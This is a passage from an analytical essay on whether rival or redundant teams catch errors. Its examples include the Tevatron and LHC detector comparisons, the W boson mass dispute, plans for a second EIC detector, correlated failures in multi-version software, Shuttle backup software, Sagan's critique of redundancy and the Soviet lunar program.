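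The Omega-b case shows that a rival can catch errors that internal review misses. DØ's physicists rechecked their analysis when they already knew the answer was wrong, and still could not find out why. Without CDF, they would probably have had no reason to look. The case deserves extra weight because Grannis and Montgomery are reporting an error by their own collaboration.

Their examples cannot show how often a second detector catches a mistake, because they chose cases that illustrated the benefit and could not include errors that both teams missed. The examples include disputes that the second detector did not settle. DØ reported an exotic particle at 5,568 MeV with a significance of 6.7 standard deviations, but CDF and three LHC experiments failed to find it. However, DØ could detect muons at angles that CDF could not, and conditions at the LHC might have broken up such a loosely bound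 particle, so the question was still open in 2023.

DØ also measured an unexpected imbalance between pairs of positive and negative muons. DØ could reverse its magnets' fields to cancel out false imbalances, but CDF could not, so CDF had no way to check the result. Two detectors need to differ to avoid sharing the same faults, but if they differ too much, one can produce results that the other cannot check. The informal rule against duplication had a similar effect on the weapons laboratories.

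### Faster results and combined data

Grannis and Montgomery also argue that competition made the teams publish sooner. Both teams wanted to measure how quickly a particle called the B<sub>s</sub> meson turns into its antiparticle and back. CDF had the better tracker for this, and physicists expected it to win, but DØ published first, in 2006, with a rough range for the answer. CDF soon followed with a more precise measurement, then improved it using essentially the same data. Grannis and Montgomery think DØ's paper prompted CDF to finish, but they call this only "a plausible interpretation". The later improvement supports them, since it suggests that CDF could have done more with the data it already had.

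The two teams could also pool their data. If two detectors independently see an excess of 3.6 standard deviations, the combined significance is about 5.1 (3.6 × √2), which is enough to claim a discovery when each result alone would count only as evidence. The Tevatron teams pooled their data to observe one of the processes that produce a single top quark, which neither team could claim to have observed alone. They also combined 15 types of CDF analysis with 13 from DØ to find evidence for the Higgs boson at three standard deviations. Their result supported its decay into particles of matter, whereas the LHC discovery had relied on other decays.

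Pooling the two detectors' data is a different benefit from using one detector to check the other. When a result needs data from both, no third detector is left to replicate it. The separate analyses still have to be compatible, which offers some protection, but two weak signals can be compatible by chance.

### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV. The Higgs boson had first appeared as a similar excess of photon pairs. ATLAS's excess was about 3.6 standard deviations and CMS's about 2.6. After allowing for the other masses at which an excess could have appeared, the figures fell to about 2 for ATLAS and a little over 1 for CMS. Neither team claimed a discovery, but theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the excess.

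By August 2016 the teams had several times as much data, and the bump had gone. It had been a fluke in both detectors, so nobody had to find a faulty instrument or a bad calculation to explain it.

This coincidence was not very surprising. Once ATLAS had a bump at 750 GeV, the chance that CMS would see an excess of at least 2.6 standard deviations at that mass by luck was about one in 200, and somewhat higher if a nearby mass would also have counted. The two collaborations publish hundreds of searches, and small bumps are common, so we should expect an occasional coincidence. The convention of waiting for five standard deviations protected them better in this case than having two detectors did.

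Something similar had happened in 1997 at HERA, a collider in Hamburg, where both general-purpose experiments saw more events than expected at the highest energies they could reach. Theorists suggested that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks might be the cause. The useful check came from a different collider, where CDF and DØ combined their data and ruled out the most relevant kind of leptoquark with masses below 242 GeV.

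### The dispute over the W boson's mass

The Standard Model predicts the mass of the W boson from other measured quantities, and a different value would be a sign of undiscovered particles. In 2022 CDF published a measurement from all its Tevatron data, with half the uncertainty of the best earlier result. The value was about seven standard deviations above the prediction, and it also disagreed with previous measurements, including CDF's own.

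| Source | Year | W mass (MeV) | Uncertainty (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | – | About 80,355 | 6 |
| DØ | 2012 | 80,375 | 23 |
| CDF | 2022 | 80,434 | 9 |
| ATLAS | 2024 | 80,367 | 16 |
| CMS | 2024 | 80,360 | 10 |

DØ was the natural detector to check CDF's W mass measurement, but its uncertainty was more than twice as large. The two results differ by about 2.4 times their combined uncertainty, which is a concern but not decisive. A second detector can only expose errors that are large compared with its own uncertainty. DØ was precise enough to check the 144 GeV bump, but CDF had spent a decade refining its W measurement to a precision that DØ had not reached.

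In early 2023, Grannis and Montgomery considered two explanations. CDF might have made a subtle mistake, or the earlier teams' results might have drifted towards one another, as sometimes happens when physicists stop looking for errors once their answer resembles the accepted one. Grannis and Montgomery expected new measurements to settle the question.

In 2024 ATLAS published an improved measurement of the W boson's mass from its 2011 collisions, and the result agreed with the Standard Model. That September CMS announced its first measurement, which was almost as precise as CDF's and also agreed with the prediction. The CMS and CDF results differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty, so at least one team has probably made an error that its stated uncertainty does not cover. Both teams had blinded their analyses with a hidden offset, which makes it unlikely that either steered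 its analysis towards a preferred answer, but blinding could not prevent errors caused by a wrong model of the detector or the proton.

The evidence now favours the lower value, but nobody has publicly identified a mistake that would account for CDF's result, and the Tevatron can't produce new collisions to test it. The ATLAS and CMS measurements are also not fully independent, because both depend on theoretical models of how quarks share a proton's momentum. As with DØ's Omega-b result, physicists have learned from comparing measurements that there is probably an error and which team probably made it, but not what the error was.

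### What ATLAS and CMS have in common

ATLAS and CMS receive protons from the same beams, so an error in the beam energy would affect both. They compare their data with many of the same theoretical calculations, and both use GEANT, a program that simulates how particles interact with matter. Both also grew out of the same community of physicists, who attended the same universities and workshops and learned many of the same methods. Any of these could produce a common-cause failure, in which both experiments go wrong for the same reason.

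In an example from the essay on the Higgs search, both collaborations in the 1990s estimated their chances of finding the particle with simplified calculations of the strong nuclear force. In many cases these greatly underestimated the background, the ordinary events that could hide a Higgs boson. Having two teams did not expose the error, because both followed the accepted practice. They were lucky that the calculations also underestimated the number of Higgs bosons, by a factor of two for the main way of producing them.

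The teams later reduced their dependence on theory by estimating backgrounds from the data. They also placed slices of their detectors in test beams to check the simulations. These precautions probably protected better against shared errors than a third detector with the same software would have. A second team is less valuable the more often failures occur in the parts the two teams still share.

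### Is a second detector worth the money?

A laboratory could spend the money for a second detector on improving the first, but at the LHC the equipment was a fairly small part of the cost. Jenni gives a ceiling of 475 million Swiss francs for materials when CERN approved construction in 1997. Even if that covered only one detector, it was a small fraction of the more than $10 billion that Inverse gives for the collider. The second team of 3,000 physicists was probably the larger expense, but universities and institutes in dozens of countries employ most of them, so CERN could not simply have transferred them all to ATLAS. ATLAS was also already so large that its members couldn't follow each other's work.

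The case for two detectors is weaker at the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC), which the US Department of Energy is building at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to study the insides of protons and nuclei. Three groups proposed detectors for it in 2021. The EIC Detector Proposal Advisory Panel (2022) preferred one called ECCE, largely because reusing an existing magnet and calorimeter made it cheaper and more likely to be ready on time. The groups then combined their ideas in a single detector, now called ePIC.

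*Charting a course to the 2nd Detector* (Fatemi and Radici, 2022) quotes the panel's finding of "a strong case for two complementary general-purpose detectors". The panel wanted the second detector to differ from the first but still be able to check a broad range of the first's measurements. However, the project's budget covered only one detector, and the panel expected a second could start three to five years later at the earliest.

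Supporters of a second detector argue that it would be cheap over the life of the collider, because construction is a one-time cost and the detector would add little to the cost of running the machine (Nadel-Turonski, 2025, *A second detector for the EIC*). But each detector would collect less data than a single detector would. According to Kim, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *A Second EIC Detector*, the two would have to share the collider's luminosity, which determines how many collisions each receives. If they shared it equally, each would have half as many events, and its statistical uncertainty would be about 41% larger. Physicists could recover much of this loss by combining the data, but each detector would be less able to check the other on rare processes.

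A second detector built later could use technologies that were not ready for ePIC, so it might avoid some of ePIC's weaknesses. The advisory panel warned that all three proposals shared some technical risks because they had grown out of the same research program. For example, all three planned to use light sensors that become noisier after exposure to radiation. A second detector built at the same time as ePIC might have had the same problems. Nadel-Turonski also notes that DØ started seven years after CDF and still contributed about as much. But Grannis and Montgomery argue that the two detectors should run together for much of the collider's life, because neither can check the other's results until both are running.

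The need to win funding also affects what kind of second detector physicists propose. Kim and colleagues list cross-checking first among their reasons, but most of their design work concerns things ePIC cannot do, such as detecting nuclear fragments that stay very close to the beam. New capabilities make a stronger case to a sponsor than a promise to repeat measurements. Livermore similarly had to justify its budget by being different from Los Alamos. If the second EIC detector becomes too specialised, it will add to the physics but replicate less of ePIC's work.

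By the summer of 2026, the second detector was still only a possibility. In July the collider's technical director, Nagaitsev (2026), listed it as a potential upgrade in *EIC Collider Status* and reported that the EIC project itself had not yet reached the stage at which the Department of Energy fixes its cost and schedule. The same month Nadel-Turonski (2026) showed two possible locations for the second detector in *2nd detector WG report* and said that its details were undefined. His group had made its case to a panel advising on future research facilities and planned a short publication for early 2027. The first detector was much further along, and in August Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First Procurement Contract Complete for New EIC Detector* (2026) announced the delivery of 1,069 lead tungstate crystals for it. Unless the funding changes, the EIC will begin with one general-purpose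 detector, and any surprising early result will have to wait years for an independent check.

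## How much does a second team help if both make the same mistakes?

Los Alamos and Livermore rely on the same archive of nuclear tests, and ATLAS and CMS rely on the same simulation program, so a fault in the shared archive or program could mislead both teams. Physicists and weapons designers can rarely say how often this happens, because they have only two teams and seldom learn about errors both missed. Software engineers have better evidence, because they can get many people to write the same program, run every version on a million inputs, and count how often two versions fail on the same input.

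### Two ways to calculate shared misses

Two teams that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent. Error correlation, the degree to which two teams fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce, raises that figure. Statisticians measure it with a number, *r*, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two teams always miss the same faults. If each team misses a fault with probability *p*, then:

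chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.3, the chance that both teams miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 0.037. This fairly modest correlation makes joint misses nearly four times as common as they would be with independent teams. The second team still catches 63% of the faults that the first team misses, but an independent second team would catch 90%.

Correlation increases the share of faults that both teams miss by a larger factor when the teams are good. If each team missed one fault in 1,000, two independent teams would both miss one in a million. With *r* at 0.3, they would both miss about 300 in a million.

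The formula doesn't explain why the misses are correlated. One possible reason is a common-cause failure, such as an error in data that every team uses. Suppose each team misses 10% of faults, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause that defeats all the teams at once, while the rest are independent. Both teams then miss 1% of all faults through the shared cause and about 0.8% through separate mistakes (roughly 0.09 × 0.09), for a total of about 1.8%.

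| Number of teams | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The figure in the last column cannot fall below 1%, no matter how many teams the sponsor adds. A sponsor with three teams would gain almost nothing from a fourth, but could cut joint misses to about 0.6% by removing half of the shared cause.

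The correlation between any two teams in this example is only about 0.09, which looks harmless. The pairwise *r* is therefore a poor guide to how much a third or fourth team would add. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted for a related reason that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies from one input to another. They built their model around that variation.

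### Some cases are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that two teams can fail on the same cases just because some cases are harder than others, even if the teams share no data and never speak to each other.

In the model, a case's difficulty is the proportion of potential teams that would get it wrong. A sponsor who hires two teams is in effect picking two at random from this population. The two fail independently on any particular case, but nobody knows in advance which case will come up.

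Suppose 10% of faults are hard and each team misses 55% of them, while the other 90% are easy and each team misses 5%. Each team's overall miss rate is still 10% (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05). Faults missed by both teams make up 30.25% of the hard faults and 0.25% of the easy ones, or 3.25% of all faults instead of 1%. The figure is higher because a fault that one team misses is more likely to be hard. Hard faults are only a tenth of the total but make up 55% of each team's misses.

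In general, the chance that both teams fail is the average difficulty squared plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much it differs between cases. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in real work. So a sponsor who has kept two teams completely apart should still expect them to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, illustrates the effect with an invented set of four possible programs and five inputs. One program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time, and two chosen at random fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate for independent failures.

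Eckhardt and Lee wanted to know whether redundancy could make software safe enough for jobs such as flight control. The usual proposal was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the versions run in parallel, with a majority vote deciding the output. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team's program would handle about 99% of inputs correctly, and that even the hardest inputs would cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. Bringing the voting system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it took 17 in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because the failures were concentrated on the same few inputs.

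Adding versions to a vote can make the result worse. If 60% of programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system failed least often with seven versions, and more often when more were added. They had to invent the difficulty of the inputs in all these examples because almost nobody had measured it in real programs.

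### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams find the same cases hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended their model to teams that deliberately use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both teams fail is then the product of their individual failure rates plus the covariance of the two patterns. The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both teams, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

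For example, suppose half of all faults are errors of calculation and half are errors of measurement. Teams using method A miss 1% of the calculation errors and 19% of the measurement errors. Teams using method B miss 19% of the calculation errors and 1% of the measurement errors. Every team misses 10% overall, but the pairs perform very differently:

| Pair of teams | Both miss a calculation error | Both miss a measurement error | Both miss, overall |
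|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| A and B | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The mixed pair misses about a fifth as many faults as two independent teams would, so a sponsor has a reason to make its teams work differently as well as keep them apart. Littlewood and colleagues add in their 2001 review that if the methods are equally good, a mixed pair should do better on average than two teams using the same method, even if the correlation stays positive.

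However, they doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project, and say the idea may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Littlewood and Miller did find one in data from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but the review calls that case rather contrived.

A team that uses a different method may also miss more faults, which can outweigh the benefit of independence. If two teams each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, 1.9% of faults get past both. If the sponsor replaces one of them with a team that misses 30% of faults but whose errors are independent of the other team's, 3% get past both.

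Keeping teams apart can have a similar drawback. Airbus used separately written programs in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because they would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers. That communication helped Boeing guard against mistakes in the requirements, which could mislead every team working from them.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

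John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, ran the best-known test of whether separate teams fail independently, which they reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to test radar reflections against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

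Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each one, so that no single test could remove a common fault from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of operation.

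The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the gap is too large for chance to be a serious explanation.

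Some pairs were much worse than the average. A program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The correlation was only about 0.22, but because each program seldom failed, that was enough to make joint failures about 150 times more common than they would have been under independence.

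Knight and Leveson then traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but the programs rounded their numbers and got borderline cases wrong. In another common fault, students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

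Every common fault that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom did not cause these mistakes. The specification did not cause them either. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that people working separately make mistakes on the same parts of a problem.

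Four programs contained the cosine mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Apparently unrelated faults in different parts of two programs also caused both to fail on the same input. A sponsor therefore can't conclude that its teams fail independently just because their lists of past mistakes overlap little.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of N-version programming, attacked the experiment, as did several of his former students. They said Knight and Leveson had used a small problem, student programmers and too little testing, and had not followed the rigorous development process that N-version programming required. In a UCLA study with six versions, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

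In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on average only 0.07% of the time, much less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The six-version study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also fixed many of the algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought left the versions little room to differ. Their own six-page specification described only what the program had to do.

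They defended their own work angrily, but they could cite a result that did not depend on their word. NASA had sponsored an experiment with 20 programs, developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended. The group that analysed it, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. This is good evidence that the original finding did not come from careless methods.

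The objection that the programs were too small is harder to dismiss. They were a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that many faults in large systems occur where components connect. Professional programmers might make different mistakes from students, but it isn't obvious that they would have fewer in common. The most experienced programmer in the experiment had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and that person's program shared several faults with other programs.

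More testing might not have helped much. In a later experiment with eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suggested that the people who write tests may overlook the same cases as the people who write programs.

The experiment tested whether the programs failed independently, though both sides sometimes treated it as a verdict on N-version programming. When researchers formed every possible group of three from the 27 programs and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%, an improvement of about 19 times. If failures had been independent, the expected improvement would have been several hundred times. The correlation therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit, but the remaining benefit was still large. However, some groups of three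 were less reliable than some individual programs.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one?

An improvement of 19 times is impressive for three times the programming work, but a sponsor could have spent the same money making one program better. In a 1997 article in *IEEE Software*, the software engineer Les Hatton argued that several versions would usually be the better choice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) summarise his case in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. Hatton accepted that separate versions do not fail independently, but argued that a vote among three versions of ordinary quality would still be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version produced with the same effort. He also expected the advantage to grow as the sponsor demanded higher reliability.

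Hatton's argument has some force because improving one program gets steadily harder. Programmers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later fixes prevent fewer failures. In a study of large IBM systems, a third of the faults would each have appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running. Showing that a program is reliable also takes more testing as the standard rises. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs to see about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure. For one failure in 10,000 uses, the tester needs about 46,000.

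Littlewood and colleagues tested Hatton's argument on data from the two large experiments and found that it did not always hold. The NASA experiment ran its programs under six conditions, and the advantage of three versions over one ranged from about 2 to 64 times. The advantage tended to be smaller when the individual programs were more reliable, which is the opposite of what Hatton expected. In Knight and Leveson's data, removing the worst programs one at a time first cut the advantage from 19 times to 7, then later raised it well above 19. These results show that a sponsor cannot assume three versions are worth the money, but they do not show that Hatton was wrong in general, because neither experiment was designed to answer this question.

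According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), the computer scientist Lui Sha argued in 2001 that a project with limited time and money should almost always build one reliable version rather than build three and vote on their outputs.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that AI language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again. The lower cost makes Hatton's side of the argument more attractive, but it does not by itself make the versions' errors less correlated, and AI models can make the same mistakes as each other, just as students do.

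Ideally, a sponsor would measure the correlation between its teams' mistakes before paying for a second team. For very reliable systems this is almost impossible, because failures are too rare to count. American regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flying hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at that level of reliability. A research program faces the same difficulty because it may make only a handful of critical decisions and cannot repeat each one many times.

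### The Space Shuttle's backup software

NASA's Space Shuttle carried software from two separate teams, but its long record doesn't show how much the second team helped. Four of its five flight computers ran identical copies of the primary software, written by IBM. Any programming error in that software would have been in all four, so NASA had Rockwell, which built the Shuttle's orbiter, write simpler backup software for the fifth. The crew could switch to it during launch or re-entry by pressing a button on the control stick.

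On 10 April 1981, during the countdown to the Shuttle's first flight, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the four primary computers, and NASA called off the launch. John Garman, a NASA software manager, later explained that changes to the primary software had created a chance of about 1 in 67 that, at startup, part of the primary computers' schedule would be one cycle out of step with the rest. The primary computers agreed with one another because they shared the error. The backup accepted data only at particular times, so it could not synchronise with them. Engineers restarted the primary computers, and the Shuttle took off two days later.

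This could count as a success for the second team, because its software exposed a real fault that years of testing had missed. But the fault stopped the launch mainly because the two programs had to keep time with each other. It might have been harmless if NASA had never installed a backup. A sponsor who adds a second system to catch errors also makes new errors possible in how the two systems interact.

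The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and no crew ever had to hand control to the backup software during a flight. Nobody learned whether the backup would have worked if the primary software had failed. The two programs used many of the same sensors and had to meet many of the same requirements, so an error in a shared sensor or requirement could have affected both.

### The price of letting either team stop work

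In the calculations at the start, a fault was caught if either team noticed it. This assumes that the sponsor acts whenever either team objects, but teams sometimes object to sound work. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, both teams approve sound work 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so the sponsor wrongly stops it 9.75% of the time.

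The sponsor could instead stop work only when both teams report a fault, but it would then miss more real faults. The table compares the rules for teams that each miss 10% of faults, raise false alarms on 5% of sound work, and make their errors independently.

| Rule for stopping work | Real faults missed | Sound work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single team decides | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two teams can stop it | 1% | 9.75% |
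| Both of two teams must agree | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two of three teams must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

A program that requires two teams to agree that there is a fault catches fewer faults than a program with one team. Two teams can also raise the same false alarm, as happened when chance produced the 750 GeV excess in both ATLAS and CMS. A majority vote among three teams catches more faults and raises fewer false alarms than a single team, but the sponsor has to pay for three teams.

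False alarms matter most when serious faults are rare. Suppose a program reviews 1,000 pieces of work and ten contain a dangerous fault. A single team catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops about 50 of the 990 sound pieces. If either of two independent teams can stop work, together they catch 9.9 of the ten on average but wrongly stop about 97 sound pieces. The second team catches 0.9 more faults and adds 47 false stops, so its veto is worth having only if a missed fault does more than about 52 times as much harm as a false stop. If the teams' misses have a correlation of 0.3 and their false alarms remain independent, the second team catches only 0.63 more faults, and the threshold rises to about 75 times.

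Some systems can safely shut down or stop when two versions of their software disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that ran two separately written programs to control its signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red and the trains waited. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. A large enough disagreement disconnected the system, but the crew could still land safely using other procedures. The leaders of a large technical program have much more reason to ignore a second team's objections if every stop loses months of work, or if they fear that a competitor will overtake them.

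## When does internal rivalry fail or do harm?

Adding a second team can do harm if it makes the first team work less well. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. American sites had been hurriedly adding guards after the attacks of September 2001. His argument applies to many kinds of backup, including some rival teams.

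### How a backup can reduce safety

An added part can cause a failure that destroys everything else. Sagan's example is an airliner's engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying when the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and bring the plane down. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces the passage, in which Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way.

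Suppose that each engine fails with probability *p*, that a share *c* of failures destroys the aircraft, and that the plane otherwise crashes only if all *n* engines stop. Then:

chance of a crash = 1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ + ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ

The table uses an absurdly high *p* of 10% to make the effect easy to see.

| Engines | Crash, if 40% of failures are catastrophic | Crash, if 1% are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
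| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.41% |

If 40% of engine failures are catastrophic, a plane is safer with one engine than with three. A flaw that every team shares limits how far extra teams can reduce the risk, but here each added engine raises the risk, because its failure could destroy the plane. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines rather than three or more. Adding guards carries a similar danger, because any of them could be an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance.

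People may also work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch the problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes an example. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq were supposed to identify a pair of helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them. The pilots shot down both helicopters, which were American, killing all 26 people aboard.

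Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking also contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. But the fault may just have been hard to see, so this is weaker evidence than the helicopter case.

Sagan's third danger is overcompensation, when people take more risks because they feel protected. He cites research finding that laws requiring child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup to the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters,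 warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers at the company initially supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold also affected.

Other explanations of the Challenger decision put less weight on the backup. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat a dangerous condition as acceptable, and followed their normal rules that night. Sagan replies that this does not explain why nobody insisted on waiting until the afternoon, when the weather would be warmer. One Thiokol manager's recollection supports Sagan. The manager had concluded that if the first ring was slow to move, "the secondary O-ring would seat."

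### Do these dangers apply to rival teams?

Sagan showed that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noted that nobody had published data on the strength of these effects, and that the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought each new guard would more plausibly reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. In the table, the force succeeds if at least one guard does.

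| Guards | Each new guard takes off 15 points | Each new guard takes off 15% | Each new guard takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The models give very different results for six guards, but in all of them two guards are better than one. A second team would do more harm than good only if shirking were severe. If one team working alone catches 90% of faults, two such teams with independent errors would do worse together only if each team's catch rate fell below about 68%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, the threshold would be about 78%.

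Bunn also argued that more guards can make each one more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. He suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks that outsiders design, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires*, using Sagan's assumptions. In the simulation, insiders made the system backfire, and shirking made that worse. Overcompensation left the system more vulnerable to insiders but did not cause a backfire. The simulation helps show how the effects interact, but it cannot establish how strong they are in practice.

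Rival teams have less reason to shirk than guards do, because each gains by finding the other's mistakes. Los Alamos, for example, did not assume that someone else had checked Livermore's X-ray laser. Shirking becomes more likely when two teams jointly approve work and neither gets credit for objecting.

The sponsor is more at risk of overcompensating. A director who knows that a second team will examine a design may approve a riskier one or reduce the first team's own testing. The program may then be no safer, even if the second team catches many errors.

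Insider threats matter most in secret programs. If two of a sponsor's laboratories hold the same secret, one person at either can give it away. Bunn replied to Sagan that one traitor among 20 guards would make little difference in a fight against three attackers, but that reasoning does not apply to leaks.

### The Soviet program to land on the Moon

Sagan's argument is about people who rely on one another too much. The Soviet Union's attempt to land a cosmonaut on the Moon had the opposite problem. Rivals would not work together, and no official could make them.

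State design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer, developed the Soviet Union's rockets. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched the first satellite and the first person into space. Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel, whose bureaus built missiles, also wanted major roles in space. Each of the three proposed a giant rocket: Korolev's N1, Chelomei's UR-700 and Yangel's R-56.

In August 1964 the Soviet government gave the Moon landing to Korolev and a separate crewed flight around the Moon to Chelomei. The following year it decided that Chelomei's rocket would carry a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau on the flight around the Moon. The Soviet Union was now paying for two lunar projects with different rockets and spacecraft, while the United States used the same Saturn V rocket and Apollo spacecraft both to orbit the Moon and to land on it. Chelomei also kept promoting his UR-700 rocket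 as a replacement for Korolev's N1. Political favour mattered as much as engineering. Chelomei employed the son of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and had Khrushchev's support. He lost much of his influence when Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964.

The most damaging quarrel was about engines. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of large rocket engines, had supplied them for Korolev's earlier rockets. Korolev wanted the N1's engines to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, but Glushko insisted on propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures, partly because he had struggled to make large kerosene engines burn steadily. Those propellants were highly toxic, and Korolev did not want them under a crew. An expert commission backed Korolev's rocket in 1962, but Glushko still did not build engines for it, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau specialised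 in aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were fairly small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, compared with five engines on the Saturn V's first stage.

The N1 made four uncrewed flights between February 1969 and November 1972, and each failed while the first stage was still burning. On the second attempt, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, it fell back and destroyed its launch pad. In 1974 the government put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old bureau, and he stopped work on the rocket.

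The Soviet program had serious handicaps besides the rivalry. In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, more than three years before the Soviet government decided to attempt one. The United States spent roughly $25 billion on Apollo. Soviet spending is hard to convert into dollars, but it was much lower. Korolev died in January 1966, before the N1 had flown.

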